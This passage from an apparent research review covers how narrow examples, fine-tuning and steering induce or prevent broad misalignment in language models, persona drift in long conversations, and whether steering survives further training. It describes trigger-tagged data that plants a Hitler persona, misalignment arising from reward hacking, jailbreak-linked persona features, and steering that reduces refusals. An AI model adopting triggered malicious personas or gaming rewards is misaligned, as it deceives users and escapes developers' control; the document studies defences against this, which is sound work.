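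Berczi and colleagues also made the persona depend on a trigger. They put tags around the facts about Hitler and mixed in an equal number of untagged answers typical of an AI assistant. The model then answered as Hitler when a question had the tags, and stayed closer to a normal assistant when it did not. Moving the tags to the assistant's answers reversed the pattern.

The method worked to varying degrees with the Terminator and with American presidents. It failed with datasets about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names. Fine-tuning on these had shifted models' behaviour in earlier work, but up to 90 examples in the prompt had practically no effect. Berczi and colleagues think that a prompt can bring out only a coherent character that is common in the pretraining data, and that lists of cities or birds do not point clearly enough to one. Their explanation is plausible, but they offer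 no independent measure of how coherent or common a character is, and it does not explain why fine-tuning on the same lists works.

### Supplying the unwanted trait during training

Prompts and steering can also prevent fine-tuning from having broad effects. In inoculation prompting, which two groups introduced in 2025, the developer adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts and removes it afterwards. In preventive steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced the same year, the developer adds a vector for the trait to the activations during training and stops adding it afterwards. For the trait of evil, the developer extracts this vector from answers the model gives when instructed to be evil and when instructed to be helpful.

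Steering a model toward a bad trait during fine-tuning can, strange as it seems, reduce how much of that trait it learns. Suppose the bad training answers fit best when the activation in the "evil" direction is 3, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary training changes the weights until they raise the activation to 3. If the developer adds a vector that contributes 2 during training, the weights have to contribute only 1, so the activation is 1 after the vector is removed. If the vector contributes 4, training pushes the weights' contribution to −1, and removing the vector leaves the model further from the trait than it began.

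In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested how well this describes the two methods. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on malicious answers and set the strength of each defence so that the model could still learn roughly half of a harmless habit, writing in capital letters, from the same data. In the table of results, the trait score runs from 0 to 100. The last row shows the model's change in the "evil" direction during training, measured with the prompt or vector removed.

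| Measure | No defence | Inoculation prompts | Preventive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait score after training | 91.7 | 31.6 | 33.3 |
| Answers in capitals | 99.4% | 54.8% | 50.8% |
| Loss on the bad answers before training | 3.70 | 3.36 | 3.97 |
| Change in the "evil" direction | +5.7 | +2.2 | −7.0 |

The two methods prevented the trait about equally well but had different effects on training. An inoculation prompt makes the bad answers less surprising, so the loss is lower and training needs to change the weights less. The vector at this strength raised the loss because it pushed the activations too far, like the vector of 4 in the example, and training counteracted the push. The loss was lowest at a strength of 0.75, but the defence kept improving at much higher strengths.

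This push in the "evil" direction can't be the whole explanation. When Grant and colleagues removed that component of the gradient, preventive steering still worked, though less well, and inoculation prompting worked as well as before.

The added prompt or vector generally has to be related to the trait. Random sentences, neutral instructions and random vectors left 95 to 98% of the trait in place. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the model learns to behave badly only when it detects the added prompt or vector, because any unusual cue should then reduce the trait.

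Preventive steering and inoculation prompting also differ in how well they work on models that already have the trait. When Grant and colleagues continued to train such a model on malicious answers, preventive steering lowered its score by 61 points compared with training without a defence, while their usual set of three inoculation prompts lowered it by 0.7 points. One fixed prompt helped somewhat, but much less than steering.

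### Results and costs

Kaczér and colleagues compared the two defences on four kinds of bad training data. Their ideal defence would stop the misalignment from spreading but still let the model learn the narrow task, even a bad one. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-7B, first on general questions and then on questions in the field of the training data.

| Training data | General, no defence | General, inoculation | General, steering | Same field, no defence | Same field, inoculation | Same field, steering |
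|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 51.6 | 53.2 | 51.3 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 22.7 | 18.1 | 3.9 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 9.8 | 0.2 | 51.7 | 52.5 | 29.7 |
| Security | 26.3 | 17.9 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 14.7 | 6.2 |

Preventive steering stopped nearly all of the spread, but in three of the four fields it also stopped much of the narrow learning. Inoculation prompting was much less effective on general questions in this model, though it worked better in one with 32 billion weights. Each figure comes from a single training run. Neither method interfered with learning two harmless tasks: an altered form of arithmetic and questions in Faroese.

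Steering worked poorly during reinforcement learning. Training on GSM8K raised a smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. With an "evil" vector added during training, accuracy ended at 66% at strength 1 and 38% at strength 5. With an inoculation prompt instead, it still reached 91%. One likely reason is that the model learns from its own answers in reinforcement learning, and the vector makes those answers worse.

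An inoculation prompt adds practically no computation, and computing the vector took less than an hour on one graphics processor. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) cite a report that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in production training at Anthropic. That misalignment came from reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating.

The larger drawback of inoculation is that some prompts may still bring out the trait. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that normally give it a Hitler persona when a question has a certain format. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler in 31% of answers in that format. With inoculation, it almost never did so unless the inoculation prompt was present, which raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even a prompt with the opposite meaning often brought the persona back. The results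 varied widely between training runs, and with a different inoculation prompt, far fewer prompts triggered the persona.

Training a model on its own answers, as in reinforcement learning, reduced the problem in another experiment with GPT-4.1. The inoculation prompt still produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers, but prompts with similar wording no longer did. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts restore a trait most strongly when they produce activations similar to those in inoculated training. Similar activations predicted this better than similar wording, though the evidence is only a correlation.

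An inoculation prompt also has to be able to produce the trait. Riché and colleagues therefore replaced the prompt with a LoRA, which they trained on the unwanted trait, kept frozen while a second LoRA learned the task, and then discarded. In three cases where prompts could not produce the trait, such as writing in a cipher the model did not know, inoculation prompting was among the least effective methods. Preventive steering worked in two of them and the LoRA in all three. The basic version of the LoRA method also left fewer and weaker triggers than inoculation prompting. Across all nine setups, however, the results were too uncertain to show how much better it was.

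A prompt, a vector and a LoRA can all supply a trait during training so that the new weights learn less of it, but they differ in what they can supply and in what remains after the developer removes them.

### Whether the three routes share a mechanism

The toxic persona feature is the best evidence for a shared mechanism. Fine-tuning on bad answers makes it more active, and steering with it produces misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also found that it is strongly active on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, especially those that ask the model to adopt a persona. This connects all three routes to one feature, but the researchers did not test whether the feature causes misalignment when narrow examples are in the prompt.

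Prompts can also counteract fine-tuning. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the facts about Hitler and then gave it examples of normal assistant answers. These examples restored 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five. The researchers interpret this as a sign that both methods change the same belief, as in Bigelow and colleagues' Bayesian formula. But two separate mechanisms could also produce these results if they pushed the answers in opposite directions and partly cancelled out.

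Even different fine-tuning datasets seem to produce misalignment in somewhat different ways. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3.1 32B on bad medical advice, after which 4.5% of its answers were misaligned. Removing a misalignment direction found in that model lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing one found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. Directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with an average cosine of 0.77, so the form of the data may matter more than the subject. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found some overlap between separately trained models. At three shared locations, activations from one model could partly replace those from another.

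Li and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning differs fundamentally from prompting. Across four models, the correlation between harmfulness and distance from the training data averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code, −0.08 with an instruction to be evil, and +0.43 with eight examples of evil answers in the prompt. This is not a fair test of the two routes, because the examples in the prompt were answers to the standard test questions, not insecure code, so there is little reason to expect their effect to weaken with distance from the code. In Olmo, the instruction gave a correlation of −0.66, almost the same as fine-tuning.

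Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained linear classifiers to tell true statements from false ones by a model's activations, scaling the scores so that the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical people who held beliefs now known to be false. Instructions, biographical facts in the prompt and fine-tuning all changed the model's answers but had little effect on the scores of those beliefs. Fine-tuning raised them by 0.05. In an emergently misaligned version of the model, the scores of false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28. That version also defended false claims 56% of the time when challenged, compared with 14% for the model fine-tuned to play a historical person.

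Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment goes deeper than role-play. Both of these models were fine-tuned, so the difference must come from the training data or the kind of statement tested, not from the route. Their study did not test misalignment caused by narrow examples in a prompt, so it doesn't establish whether that is closer to role-play or to misalignment caused by fine-tuning.

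To test whether in-context learning and fine-tuning produce harmful answers in the same way, researchers could put the same narrow examples in one model's prompt and fine-tune a copy on them. They could then remove the toxic persona feature, or an equivalent direction, from both models. If this stopped the harmful answers in both, and removing a random direction of the same size did not, the two routes would share at least that step. If it stopped them only in the fine-tuned copy, the examples in the prompt must be producing similar answers in another way.

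## What lasts through long use and further training

A behaviour may fade during a long conversation, continue after the developer removes the prompt or vector behind it, or disappear when someone trains the model further. These need separate tests, because a method can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a model can gradually stop following a system prompt even though the full text is still in its context.

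### Instructions and personas over many turns

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models keep following instructions over 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. The instructions came from real users, such as to be snarky or to avoid pronouns, and another language model checked every reply. Averaged over eleven models, accuracy on a single instruction given in the first turn fell by 26% between the first reply and the last. It fell by 38% with three instructions given at the start, and by 63% when users added the three one at a time, though the last drop is partly due to the number of instructions rising from one to three. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with a single instruction.

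When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the researchers dropped the oldest turns, which may have removed the instruction itself and caused some of this decline. But accuracy also fell when users replaced the instruction every five or ten turns, so that it was never far back. Each replacement brought accuracy back to its first-turn level, after which it often fell faster than before. Models can evidently still follow a new instruction after forty turns, but they have trouble continuing to follow an older one.

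Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, gave seven models eight fictional characters to play, including HAL 9000, in dialogues of over 100 rounds. They cut each dialogue off at ten different points and asked the same test questions after each cut. The models stayed in character less and less as the dialogues grew longer, even though the longest dialogue fitted in the context window. The decline was steeper when users asked for things like recipes and travel plans than when they interviewed the character, and it was smaller in larger models.

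The models mostly went back to their default behaviour. By the last round, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished a model's answers with a persona from its answers without one. The personas had made the models more likely to answer harmful requests, and this effect faded too.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes one proposed cause of drift, that the system prompt gets less attention as the conversation grows. Imitation may also contribute. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), two models with different system prompts talked to each other in 200 conversations. Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to follow the other model's.

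Models' imitation of earlier replies can also help an instruction last. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) reports that models followed early instructions at least as well in longer conversations as in shorter ones when the researchers supplied earlier replies that complied. Those replies probably served as examples, as the in-character replies in the interviews may have done. By the same reasoning, a reply that breaks an instruction becomes an example of breaking it. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often brings compliance back to 90–100%.

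Behaviour learned in training can also drift during a conversation, even though the model's weights do not change. Developers train chat models to act as a helpful assistant, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked this role in the activations of three models. The activations moved away from it most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, while coding conversations were generally stable. *ContextEcho* (2026) found drift in long coding sessions, but the amount varied greatly among 23 models.

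### The three methods in the same conversation

*DIAL* (2026) compares a prompt, steering and a LoRA over ten turns. The steering method uses a small network that takes an instruction and computes a new change to the activations at every token. The LoRA was trained on the same targets, but it takes the instruction from a line at the start of the model's reply. Two judges scored how strongly each reply expressed a concept, from 0 to 2. The prompt and the LoRA received the instruction only in the first turn in one test and in every turn in the other.

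| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 | Turn 10, instruction repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 1.27 |
| LoRA | 1.62 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 1.35 |
| Steering | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 | – |
| Steering and prompt | – | – | – | 1.62 |

An unadapted model scored 0.16 at turn 10. The LoRA's matrices B and A were active throughout and only the line with the instruction was missing, so the LoRA's drop is not evidence that weight changes wear off. The experiment did not include a LoRA trained for one fixed behaviour, which needs no such line.

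Steering lost more than half its effect even though it stayed on throughout, probably because it was trained only on single requests. When the researchers put unrelated turns before half of the training requests, the total for concept, relevance and fluency stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 in all ten turns, compared with 0.75 at turn 10 without this change.

A constant vector may fail in a different way. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) held 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B about five concepts. They extracted vectors from average activations, then filtered out directions in which other concepts vary more than the target does. The table shows the share of replies that were fluent and on concept.

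| Method | First turn | Twentieth turn |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered vector | 93% | 80% |
| System prompt | 91% | 71% |
| Vector extracted by Panickssery and colleagues' method | 36% | 10% |

With the system prompt, replies stayed fluent but gradually lost the concept. With the filtered vector, the share of replies on concept rose from 95% to 98%, so nearly all the failures at the end were in fluency. The unfiltered vector made the model repeat itself. These results cover only five concepts in one model, but they suggest that the effect of a prompt tends to fade, while applying a constant vector tends to damage the text.

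Steering can also keep its full effect through one long answer. *VERS* (2026) added a vector at paragraph breaks to keep a reasoning model from expressing doubt. This removed at least 99% of the detected doubt at every position up to the 50th paragraph, whereas a random vector of the same length had little effect.

### Recovery while the vector is still active

A model steered off topic sometimes returns to the question partway through its answer, even though the steering continues. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards an unrelated subject, such as body positions, while asking them to explain things such as how to calculate a probability. They set the steering strength so that a model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average.

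Under steering, Llama 3.3 70B openly started over in 7.4% of 4,877 answers, with phrases such as "Wait, I made a mistake!" The last attempt was better than the first in 3.8% of all its answers, compared with less than 1% for each of the four smaller models. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers.

The model might try to correct itself because it detects the vector, or because it reacts to the off-topic text it has just written. To test this, the researchers gave the model the start of an off-topic answer and let it continue. Without steering, it tried to correct itself 7 to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those attempts succeeded. With steering, it tried 2 to 3% of the time, and about half of those attempts succeeded. The text alone is therefore enough to prompt a correction, and the vector makes recovery harder.

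Recent on-topic text seems to account for only about half of the improvement after a restart. The researchers compared real recoveries with steered answers that continued from an on-topic passage of the same length. Both improved on ordinary steered answers, but the real recoveries improved 2.1 times as much.

Instructing Llama 3.3 70B to get back on track after going off topic raised its rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 14.8%. These figures exclude answers that return to the subject without saying so. They also come from steering with vectors unrelated to the question, so they are a poor guide to how often a model would recover from useful steering, such as a push towards shorter answers.

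### After the prompt or vector is gone

Deleting a prompt or switching off a steering vector does not always end its effect on the current conversation. Replies the model has already written stay in the context and can affect later text, as when the steered "Sorry" led OLMo to continue with a refusal. The KV cache also stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model does not have to recompute them. Those computed while the prompt or vector was active may still carry some of its influence.

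*KVEraser* (2026) describes how a passage can still influence a model after it is deleted from the cache. The keys and values of later tokens remain, and the model computed them with the passage in context. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) uses the same effect deliberately. It edits the cache once after the prompt, and the edit continues to influence the answer without further steering.

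In ordinary steering, the cache may matter much less. *VERS* ran 789 finished answers through the model twice, once with the vector at the paragraph breaks and once without it. Because the text was the same both times, the vector could affect the tokens between the breaks only through the cache, and it had very little effect on them.

A behaviour can fade even while text that shows it remains in the context. In the ten-turn test, the LoRA's first reply expressed the concept strongly and stayed in the context, but by the last turn the concept was no more common than in an unadapted model's replies. Starting a new conversation removes both the old text and the cache.

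Detaching a separate LoRA restores the original model exactly (*Right Tool, Right Job*, 2026), but it doesn't erase anything the model wrote while the LoRA was attached.

### Steering that fits into existing weights

Steering can also last because a developer has built it into the weights. Whether this is possible depends on the operation. Suppose a weight matrix W takes an input z and adds Wz to the residual stream. To amplify whatever Wz contains in a direction d of length one, the developer can replace the matrix with

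W′ = W + a·d(dᵀW)

where a is the strength. If d is (1, 0), a is 0.5 and the old output is (4, 1), the new output is (6, 1). An old output of (0, 1) doesn't change, so this operation can strengthen a tendency but can't create one. A negative a weakens the direction instead. The operation fits into the matrix because it multiplies something that already depends on z.

To build a constant vector v into a model's weights, a weight change ΔW would have to satisfy ΔW·z = v for every input z. But doubling z doubles the left side and leaves v the same, so no matrix can do this unless v is zero. A bias term could hold v, but many current models have no bias at these points. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* therefore treats constant vectors as impossible to build in. This is slightly too strong, because Skianis and Likas approximated one with an MLP unit whose activation hardly varies.

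### Brevity after further training

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* amplifies a direction for brevity in five models with 3 to 14 billion weights. It finds the direction by comparing activations with and without an instruction to answer very briefly. The 300 test questions invite long answers but include the same instruction, so the test measures how much shorter answers become when the user has already asked for a short one.

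They then trained all the weights further, in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used 262,144 example answers from a general dataset. Reinforcement learning used about 420 training steps in which another model scored the answers. The share of the steering effect that remained is

(original length − length after training) / (original length − steered length)

For Qwen3-14B after supervised training, this is (30.8 − 26.8)/(30.8 − 17.1), or 29%. The table gives average answer lengths in tokens.

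| Model | Original | Steered | After supervised training | Effect kept | After reinforcement learning | Effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 100% | 54.6 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 118% | 77.4 | 109% |
| Llama 3 8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 122% | 75.1 | 102% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 29% | 15.3 | 113% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −3% | 74.5 | 96% |
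| Average | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 73% | 59.4 | 103% |

The models kept an average of 73% of the effect after supervised training, but no single model was close to that average. In three models the effect stayed the same or grew, SOLAR lost all of it, and Qwen lost most of it, even though Qwen's answers grew by only about ten tokens.

The same reinforcement learning also shortened unsteered models' answers, from 107.8 to 95.9 tokens. After training, the steered models' answers were 36.5 tokens shorter than the unsteered models', compared with 47.1 tokens shorter before training. By this measure, about 77% of the effect survived instead of 103%. The researchers report no such control for brevity under supervised training, so some of the 73% may come from the training data.

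The researchers also steered the same models to refuse less. On average, supervised training removed 69% of that effect and reinforcement learning removed 2%. About 0.1% of the supervised examples were refusals, while few examples directly opposed brevity. The researchers conclude that steering loses more of its effect when further training opposes it. This is plausible, but they did not vary the share of opposing examples, and their conclusion doesn't explain why SOLAR's brevity disappeared.

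The two runs differed too much for these figures to show whether reinforcement learning is gentler than supervised training. They used different data, and the supervised run had more than twice as many steps and a learning rate ten times as high. Supervised training also taught the model to copy complete refusals, while reinforcement learning only gave low scores to harmful answers. A fair comparison would use the same prompts and change the weights by a similar amount.

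### How behaviour returns while the edit remains

One might expect a behaviour to return because training has undone the edit. To check, the researchers compared the steering edit E with the later change U from training:

share undone = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

The brackets mean the sum of entry-by-entry products. If E is (10, 0) and U is (−0.05, 3), training has undone 0.5% of the edit, although it has changed the other entry by much more. Across all 20 training runs, including the SOLAR run in which answers went back to their full length, training undid at most 0.79% of the edit and 0.09% on average.

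Part of the reason is that training changed the weights very little. Along the brevity direction, the supervised update was on average about 1.4% as large as the original weights. Even if it had directly opposed the edit, an update of that size could have undone at most about 1.4% of an edit with a strength of 1, or about 2.7% at a strength of 0.5. The low share therefore doesn't show that training avoided the edit. The more informative result is that such a small change was enough to restore the behaviour.

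The change must have worked through another mechanism, which the researchers did not identify. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that very different vectors can produce the same behaviour. One could test whether the behaviour now depends on other directions by steering along the original direction again after training. If it does, the steering should have less effect than it did the first time.

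Checking that the edit is still in the weights therefore doesn't confirm that the behaviour has survived. The researchers recommend testing the behaviour after every round of training. Where possible, they prefer to keep the vector outside the model, so that the developer can compute a new one for the trained model.

### Whether behaviour from LoRA lasts

There is little comparable evidence for LoRA. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* did not test models that had learned brevity by fine-tuning, and all its later training changed the full weights. In the closest experiment, Plaut (2026) used LoRA for two successive rounds of training (*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*).

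Plaut trained four models with 7 to 14 billion weights to use simulated tools. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's medicine but doesn't say how much. Before training, a model guessed the dose. After training on pairs of safer and less safe solutions, it asked the user for the dose. Plaut then trained the models to be more helpful and measured how much of the safety gain remained, using models trained only on helpfulness as the baseline. For example, if the safety score is 2.5 after safety training alone, 1.5 after helpfulness training alone, and 2.34 after safety training followed by helpfulness training, then (2.34 − 1.5)/(2.5 − 1.5), or 84%, of the gain remains.

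The actual average was also 84%, with individual models between 64% and 105%. In the reverse order, only 4 to 11% of the helpfulness gain survived safety training. Both orders used LoRA, so the method alone can't determine how long a behaviour lasts. Plaut did not rule out that the helpfulness training was too weak to change most earlier behaviour. The study also used only one benchmark and one kind of training.

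Older work is less favourable to low-rank LoRA. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on six tasks in a row. When the methods reached similar accuracy on each new task, low-rank LoRA forgot earlier tasks more than higher-rank LoRA or full fine-tuning did.

LoRA may do less damage to earlier learning when it is used only for the later training. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) analyses a simplified network trained on one task by updating all its weights, then on a second with LoRA. LoRA preserved more of the first task than full fine-tuning did, but this advantage disappeared once the network had specialised in the first task.

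Behaviour from full fine-tuning doesn't always last either. Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, for example, was quickly reversed. Researchers could compare how well LoRA and built-in steering last by using each to shorten a model's answers by the same amount, then training both versions and an unadapted copy on the same ordinary data.
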